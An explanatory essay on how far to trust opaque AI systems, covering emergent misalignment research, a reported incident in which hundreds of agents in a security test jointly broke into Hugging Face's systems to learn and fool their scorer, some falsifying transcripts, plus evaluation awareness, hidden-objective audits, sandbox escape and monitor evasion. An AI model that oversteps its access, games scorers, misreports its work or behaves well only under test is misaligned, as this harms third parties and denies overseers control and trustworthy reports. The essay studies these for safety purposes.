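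Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that code wasn't needed to make a model broadly misaligned. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice in one field at a time, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each kind of wrong advice had this effect, but correct advice in the same fields didn't. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten ways to get money quickly, and it began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

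The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning. A score carries much less information than an example to copy, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training was drawing on something the model had already learned. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and occasionally took on another character in that reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

To look for this character inside GPT-4o, the team extracted features with a sparse autoencoder and went through these steps:

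1. They measured 2.1 million features on 44 test questions, before and after the harmful training.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They raised each of these in the original model, to see whether it became misaligned, and lowered them in the misaligned models, to see whether those recovered.
4. They looked up the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the greatest effect.

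The feature with the strongest effect responded in ordinary text mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters, including a war criminal and the villain of a story. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Lowering it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective on the one trained on bad legal advice. These results require strong interventions, which can make a model's answers incoherent, so the team limited incoherent answers to 10%.

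This explains why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general, which is puzzling from the training data alone because the two behaviours seem to have little in common. Inside the model they share a feature, perhaps because an untrustworthy character is the sort of author who would write both insecure code and malicious text.

### How well the persona explanation has held up

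A competing explanation is that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training, and some findings support it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned worsened more. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. That version had little safety training to wear away, so erosion can't be the whole explanation.

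The villain is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity had fallen most during the harmful training. Raising some of these features made misaligned models behave well again, but lowering them in the original model often had little effect. The loss of the helpful character therefore seems to contribute to the problem without being enough to cause it.

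*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this sort of analysis on four models with public weights. Harmful training strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the characters that people use to get round a model's safety rules, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Raising a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned in models that had behaved well before.

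They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This links the mechanism to a possible source in the original training data. It doesn't prove that the stories created the features, because a feature could respond to villains without having come from those texts. Testing this would require training a model from scratch without such stories, which is very expensive.

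The behaviour also appears in fewer models than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on the insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models tested, but the two with published sizes also had more than 200 billion weights. Neither account of the mechanism explains why size should matter so much.

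### What each explanation lets developers repair

Wang and colleagues reversed the effect by training the insecure-code model on only 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave no misaligned answers to their questions. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the problem could often be prevented by stopping training early. They saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no misalignment yet. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, they could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

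Developers can make either repair without knowing about persona features, because an explanation based on training alone is enough to suggest choosing better examples or stopping sooner. Monitoring the features can, however, give developers an early warning. Wang and colleagues report that the villain feature sometimes became more active before their test questions revealed any misalignment. A developer who watched it could be suspicious of a dataset that looked innocent, even when, as with the insecure code, a search for malicious remarks would find none.

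A warning that doesn't depend on test questions would be valuable, because test questions can make a repair look more complete than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. On standard questions the models appeared aligned, whatever the proportion of insecure code. When the instructions mentioned coding, they gave misaligned answers, and did so more often the more insecure code they had been trained on. A model may therefore score 0% for misalignment on one set of questions only because those questions don't resemble its harmful training. Monitoring the villain feature doesn't guarantee a warning either, since developers know to watch it only because an earlier model had already gone wrong in the same way.

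### What the agents were trying to do at Hugging Face

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own over many steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI had given these agents a security test called ExploitGym, in which each had to obtain a piece of secret data by exploiting one particular weakness in a program.

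OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and on about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts recorded each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the notes that a model writes before it acts. The investigators' descriptions of what an agent believed or wanted are based mainly on these notes. After picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent behind each one, they concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for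 well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The records suggest that the agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how their work would be scored, rather than the answers to the test, which would have been the more obvious target. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited in the required way. Many agents had worked out that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use to them. They could already produce the secret data without solving the task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, but the agents put much of their joint effort into learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

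To measure the motives, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason each one gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
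| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are nearly equally common, so this count doesn't show which mattered more. The AI readers also chose a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scorer.

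The investigators acknowledged that this was uncertain. They thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, and they hadn't had time to check the labels carefully. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading. These AI readers made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled the investigators. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment.

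The notes may not have described the agents' actual reasoning. Claude said it had carried the 1 when it hadn't, but it gave that account after it had answered. The agents wrote their notes before they acted, which makes it more likely that the notes affected what they did. A better test would have been to give the same agents tasks they could solve, or correct information about the scoring, and see whether they still joined. The investigators couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. They could read the reasons it had given, but they couldn't change its situation in the way that Wang and colleagues had changed a feature.

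There is stronger evidence that the agents hadn't simply misunderstood their instructions. In the transcripts that the investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, and none concluded that the attack was part of it. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. Another recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

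Knowing these reasons, developers can remove impossible tasks from their tests, tell agents how the scoring works, and make it harder for them to exchange messages. But the reasons don't explain why these models cheated together on an impossible task instead of reporting that it was impossible. They also don't help much in predicting how the same models would respond to a different kind of difficulty.

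That would require an explanation by training, a question that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, and the company has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. Training may therefore have rewarded some of this behaviour, and METR had called for investigators to look into that possibility. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among its questions whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular runs of reinforcement learning. Investigators could use much the same method as OpenAI did with the goblins, comparing the rewards for attempts that included cheating with the rewards for attempts at the same task that didn't. Finding the cheating would be harder than searching for the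 word "goblin", because investigators would first have to recognise it in transcripts that are too long for people to read.

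## From 2018: how far to trust a system that is not understood

Most people who rely on trained networks can't wait until somebody explains how the networks work. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that users often don't have to wait. Their paper is about computer simulations with too many steps for any human to check, but they think much of the argument applies to other uses of computers.

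The argument starts from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge, which holds that people are justified in a belief if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next cup will probably be good too, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

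Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require it, because scientists spend a lot of effort on exactly this. They describe four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
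- Robustness. Scientists build several different models and see whether they agree. One team compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic. One represented individual Italians and their contacts, while the other divided the population into small areas linked by travel.
- The history of successes and failures with the method.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

Each source needs its own support. For example, a simulation that starts from random positions isn't reliable if its random-number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of support ends.

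Some of this evidence is much harder to get for a neural network. Programmers can verify a weather simulation against its equations, but nobody has an equation for whether a photograph shows a cat. Agreement between networks also means less if they learned from the same data. Two classifiers trained on the horse photographs with text in the corner could agree on every picture because both relied on the text. People who trust a network therefore have to rely mainly on validation and its record.

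### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had good evidence that the drug helped.

Plausible explanations have sometimes led doctors to harm people. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to come back. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people who took the supplements were more likely to get lung cancer and to die.

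If a careful trial is better evidence than a good theory, a hospital that rejects the most accurate model because nobody can explain it may be giving its patients worse diagnoses for no good reason. This argument is strong, but regulators approve a drug only for particular illnesses and doses, so the comparison with drugs supports using a network only for tasks on which somebody has tested it. The old pneumonia models would have failed this requirement even if they had been readable, because researchers had tested how well they predicted deaths under the usual care, not how well they identified patients who could safely stay at home.

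The main reply to the comparison with drugs is that a drug stays the same. Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, but developers replace their models every few months. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a new version may make a model obsolete before anyone can finish reviewing it.

The new version may also be worse. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking for permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. GPT-6 Astra's record did not carry over to its successor. OpenAI found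 this out by testing the new version separately, as a drug company would test a new drug.

A hospital could avoid this problem by insisting on a model with fixed weights, but the model's inputs could still change. Human biology changes slowly, even though patients' bodies differ and the people who take a drug often differ from those in its trials. A chatbot, however, can get a kind of request tomorrow that nobody has made before.

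### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers run a system 3,000 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The testers can therefore put a 95% upper limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the failure rate. If the rate were any higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

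If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. The true number could be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

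A single failure in the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Whether 1,000 failures a day are acceptable depends on their consequences. They might be acceptable in a program that suggests film titles, but not in one that sets drug doses.

For the most dangerous systems, the required testing would take far too long. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software whose failure could cause a crash. Engineers commonly aim for less than one such failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, they would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, they would still need 340 years.

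Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer compares the results. If each of two programs fails once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they should fail together only once in a million uses. But experiments had shown that separate programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Engineers therefore can't assume independence, and proving it at such low failure rates would take about as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

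Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record should lead somebody to expect. Suppose that, before testing, a person considers every possible failure rate equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the next m will also succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 successes, the chance of another 3,000 in a row is about 50%, and the chance of another 30,000 is 9%. To be confident about a period much longer than the test, a person needs strong evidence besides the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and doubted that it could justify claims of one failure in a billion hours.

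Both papers were about ordinary software, which people had written and could read line by line, so the limit applies to testing in general, even when the program is readable. But aircraft engineers can also review the code against a specification of what each part should do. Developers of a trained network have much less of this supporting evidence, so they have to rely more on a test record that aircraft engineers would consider insufficient on its own.

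Exhaustive testing can't solve the problem either. Durán and Formanek cite work by John Symons and Jack Horner that explains why nobody could test all the possible paths through a large piece of software on any human timescale. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ paths.

### When the test is not like the use

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use. A difference between the distribution of the trials and that of the cases in use is called a distribution shift.

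In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found a serious problem with networks they had trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from different American hospitals. One network scored an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospital systems that had supplied its training data, but 0.815 on X-rays from another system. About a third of the X-rays from one of the original systems showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, so they could do fairly well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease, but this didn't help when all the X-rays came from somewhere else.

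A weakness that rarely shows up in testing can cause many failures if conditions change. A system might always be right except on one unusual kind of case, where it fails half the time. If that kind makes up one in 100,000 of the cases the testers sample from, 3,000 trials will probably not include it, and the testers will report an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. If it makes up one in 100 of the cases in use, the system will fail 0.5% of the time, or 5,000 times in a day with a million uses.

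The trials also have to be independent. If testers produce 3,000 questions by rewording 30 originals 100 times each, and the system tends to treat all versions of a question alike, the testers learn little more than they would from 30 trials, for which the upper limit is about 10%.

Choosing a fair sample is especially hard with language models because they do so many different things. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model might refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user gradually changes the context.

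OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes tests that were too narrow. Employees using a model that could work on a task for a long time saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. A model that takes thousands of steps has many more opportunities to do something unwanted than one that answers a question. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. It concluded that tests should match real use in both the kind and the length of the tasks. This is good advice, but the company could follow it only after it had seen real use.

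### When a system can tell that it is in a test

Software can behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a tablet of aspirin has the same effect whether or not the patient is in a trial. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and reduce their pollution while it lasted. Repeating the official test would never have exposed that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

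A language model can do something similar without being programmed to. Its training text contains many descriptions of tests, and made-up scenarios often feel artificial. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from about 13% to less than 1% across a varied set of tests.

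Some of this improvement seems to have come from the model recognising the tests rather than becoming more honest. After the training, its chain of thought mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed such remarks, covert actions became more common, and when they added them, covert actions became rarer. The researchers couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement this explained, partly because a model may recognise a test without writing this down.

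Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials then provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The 3/n rule therefore puts the upper limit for its failure rate in ordinary use at 1% (3/300) instead of 0.1% (3/3,000). If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about ordinary use.

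The problem persisted in newer models. Anthropic reported later in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with such remarks, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had seen so many of these remarks in its early testing of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. According to Sharma's summary in *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also warns that models may behave safely in tests and differently in use.

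A model can behave better when it recognises a test without planning to deceive anyone, just as people drive more carefully when they see a police car. But a good score could then mean either that the model is well behaved or that the test was easy to recognise. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real tasks, and they can monitor what models do in ordinary use. Anthropic's experiment also gives researchers a reason to look inside a model, because they can suppress the signs of recognition and check whether the model still does well.

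### Checking the answer instead of the system

For some tasks, nobody needs to trust the system. If an opaque program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it. Checking the factors takes less time than finding them, and the check works equally well however they were found.

Mathematical proofs can work the same way. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, people or programs write every step in a precise form. A small checking program accepts the proof only if each step follows by a permitted rule. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean. Anyone could run the checker on its proofs without knowing how the network found them. When Google's Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard a year later, it wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so human graders had to read them.

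The checker doesn't guarantee that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Somebody who didn't know this might expect a − b + b always to equal a, but 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, although these are usually much shorter than the proof.

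In 2026, OpenAI claimed that a system of 10,000 AI agents had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Such a proof would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. Beisbart noted in October that disputes about the discovery remained. The agents' success at other problems doesn't establish whether this proof is correct. Mathematicians could settle that by checking the whole proof, and they wouldn't need to understand the agents to do so.

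Scientists usually check a system's predictions by experiment. AlphaFold first became known through a competition that biologists hold every two years. Entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so the program couldn't have seen the answers in its training data. Beisbart thinks AlphaFold's record since then justifies believing that its next prediction will be at least an excellent approximation.

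That seems right for most proteins, but the record covers only those that laboratories have measured. They can't measure all 200 million, and the measured ones are not a random sample, since some proteins are much harder to study than others. When Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data, they found that even some very confident predictions were wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. A biologist can use a prediction immediately to get ideas for an experiment, but should measure a particular pocket in the protein before designing a drug to fit it.

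Many important tasks allow no such check, or only one that comes too late:

- If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another crime, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have committed it.
- Someone who asks for a summary of 70,000 messages can't check that it left out nothing important without reading them.
- Running a computer program can show that it gives the right results on the cases tried, but not that it contains no hidden security flaw.
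- An agent with access to a company's systems may delete a file or send an email before anyone has looked at what it is doing.

In the last case, developers can sometimes make checking possible by requiring the agent to propose each action and wait for approval. The agent then loses much of the speed that made it useful, and people who approve hundreds of harmless actions a day tend to stop reading them.

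### The argument that people need to understand these systems

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many of the risks of AI come from opacity. Developers who can't look inside a model can't rule out that it has learned to deceive people or seek power, because a model that did either well might never show it in a test. They also can't know how many ways there are around its safety rules. He added that opacity keeps people from using models where mistakes could be very harmful or where the law requires an explanation, such as in mortgage decisions.

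Amodei expected extremely powerful systems within a few years and thought it unacceptable for people not to know how those systems work. He wanted something like a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

The best reason to agree with him is that an explanation of how a system works can cover cases nobody has tested. Somebody who knows how the two-unit network counts its inputs can work out its output for inputs that aren't in the table. With a complete explanation of a large model, it would matter much less whether the tests resembled the use or whether the model recognised the tests.

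Anthropic had already tried out the idea in an exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the known faults of the programs that score models in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, these programs supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three worked it out. The fourth failed, and it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

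This shows that access can help, but not that interpretability was why some teams succeeded. Those teams could also search the training data, which contained documents about the faults. In ordinary models, a dangerous tendency might not have such an obvious source.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability methods are unlikely to give high confidence that a model is safe. They leave part of the computation unexplained, and it is much harder to prove that a model has no deceptive process than to find one. He still wants developers to use them, but as one of several imperfect defences.

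Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and a scan detects 80% of such faults without ever raising a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a fault, and the scan misses 20 of them and clears the 900 sound ones. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 920 chance of having a fault, or about 2%. This is much lower than 10%, but a clean scan alone would not justify releasing a system that could cause a catastrophe. The real figure is also uncertain, because researchers can measure the detection rate only on faults they know about, which are often ones they put there themselves.

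Amodei is right that complete understanding would provide something that tests can't. Nanda is probably right that developers won't have it for some time, and the partial explanations available now justify much less confidence. They can reveal that a model is unsafe, as the heat maps did for the horse classifier, but rarely that it is safe.

### What a safety case has to contain

No single kind of evidence is enough, so developers have borrowed the safety case, a way of combining several kinds, from other industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues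 at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that safety cases could help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, though questions about the method remained open.

The basic pattern is a claim, an argument and evidence. A developer might claim that an agent can't reach the internet during training, argue that its computers have no outside connection, and offer as evidence a series of failed attempts to break out. Critics then have much more to examine than a test score alone. They can challenge a particular step, for instance by asking who made the attempts and whether they were as capable as the agent.

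A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the aircraft's safety case full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. The people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption.

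OpenAI adopted the term "safety case" two months after the Hugging Face incident. Its post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning of their most capable models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

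The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the company thinks they should cover. Developers would

- check the training tasks, using both AI agents and people, and avoid rewarding models that cheat
- track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds beyond which work can't proceed
- hide the chain of thought from the programs that score a model, so that training doesn't teach it to evade monitoring
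- attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run, to find gaps before a model does
- store records of what agents do in a form that can't be altered
- monitor agents live, with a system that alerts a person and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm

Several of these guidelines respond to what went wrong in July, when some agents falsified their own transcripts. The guidelines are meant to make training safe enough without requiring anyone to explain how a model computes its outputs, which nobody can do. They apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover what happens when employees or customers use the finished model.

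By November, the company had extended the approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, the company doesn't yet fully rely on a model to behave well, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

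The company calls this defence in depth, and expects other layers to limit the harm when one fails. If a sandbox fails to stop one escape attempt in 100, and a monitor misses one escape in 100, an agent should get past both only once in 10,000 attempts. But this is true only if the failures are independent, which engineers once assumed of separately written aircraft programs. An agent clever enough to get out of the sandbox may also be better than average at fooling the monitor. In the worst case, the monitor misses every escape from the sandbox and so adds no protection.

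Mowshowitz doubts that even a full version of OpenAI's September guidelines would be enough, although he thinks it would be far better than current practice. Another weakness is that the developer writes the argument and usually runs the tests. Business Standard notes that much of the testing is still done inside the companies that make the models. A safety case would be more convincing if outsiders could repeat the tests and reject the case. An independent adviser in the Nimrod case didn't catch the errors, so outsiders also need the time and willingness to find fault.

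### Which evidence suits which use

Deciding how far to trust a system is hard partly because people mean different things by trust. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that separates performance trust, the belief that something is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. A weapon that reliably hits its targets may deserve performance trust, but it doesn't deserve moral trust if it ignores nearby civilians. A more restrained weapon might score worse on a test of how often it strikes. Wood adds that soldiers at war might trust a drone that peacekeepers would not.

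A test record is mainly evidence of how well a system performs. That may be all a hospital needs for a program that sorts X-rays, provided that the program's weights stay fixed, the hospital tests it on its own patients, and somebody keeps comparing its results with later diagnoses. Failures will be frequent enough to measure and will usually affect one patient at a time. An explanation of how the program works would still help to find hidden faults, but the hospital needn't wait for one if the program clearly does better than the alternatives.

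When people can easily check each answer, as with a factorisation or a formal proof, they should do so and needn't worry much about the system's record. For decisions about bail or credit, where the outcomes are hard to check, Rudin's argument for readable models is the best guide.

The same opaque system can also need different evidence depending on what it is allowed to do. Wood and Rebera imagine one that flags possible threats for security guards. If it wrongly flags an unarmed person, a guard can see the mistake on the video. If the system controls a weapon that fires on its own, nobody may be able to stop it in time. The same error rate that is tolerable when the system alerts guards would be unacceptable when it controls the weapon.

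General-purpose agents are the hardest case because they meet new kinds of task every day, may recognise when they are being tested, and can take actions that nobody can undo. Their worst failures may be too rare to measure in advance and too serious to learn about from experience. People need evidence that these agents are sincere as well as skilled, and neither test scores nor current interpretability methods can provide much evidence of sincerity. A well-argued safety case can support limited use, with restricted access, live monitoring and human approval for irreversible actions. If a developer can't make that case for a particular kind of access, such as control of a power grid, the agent shouldn't have that access.
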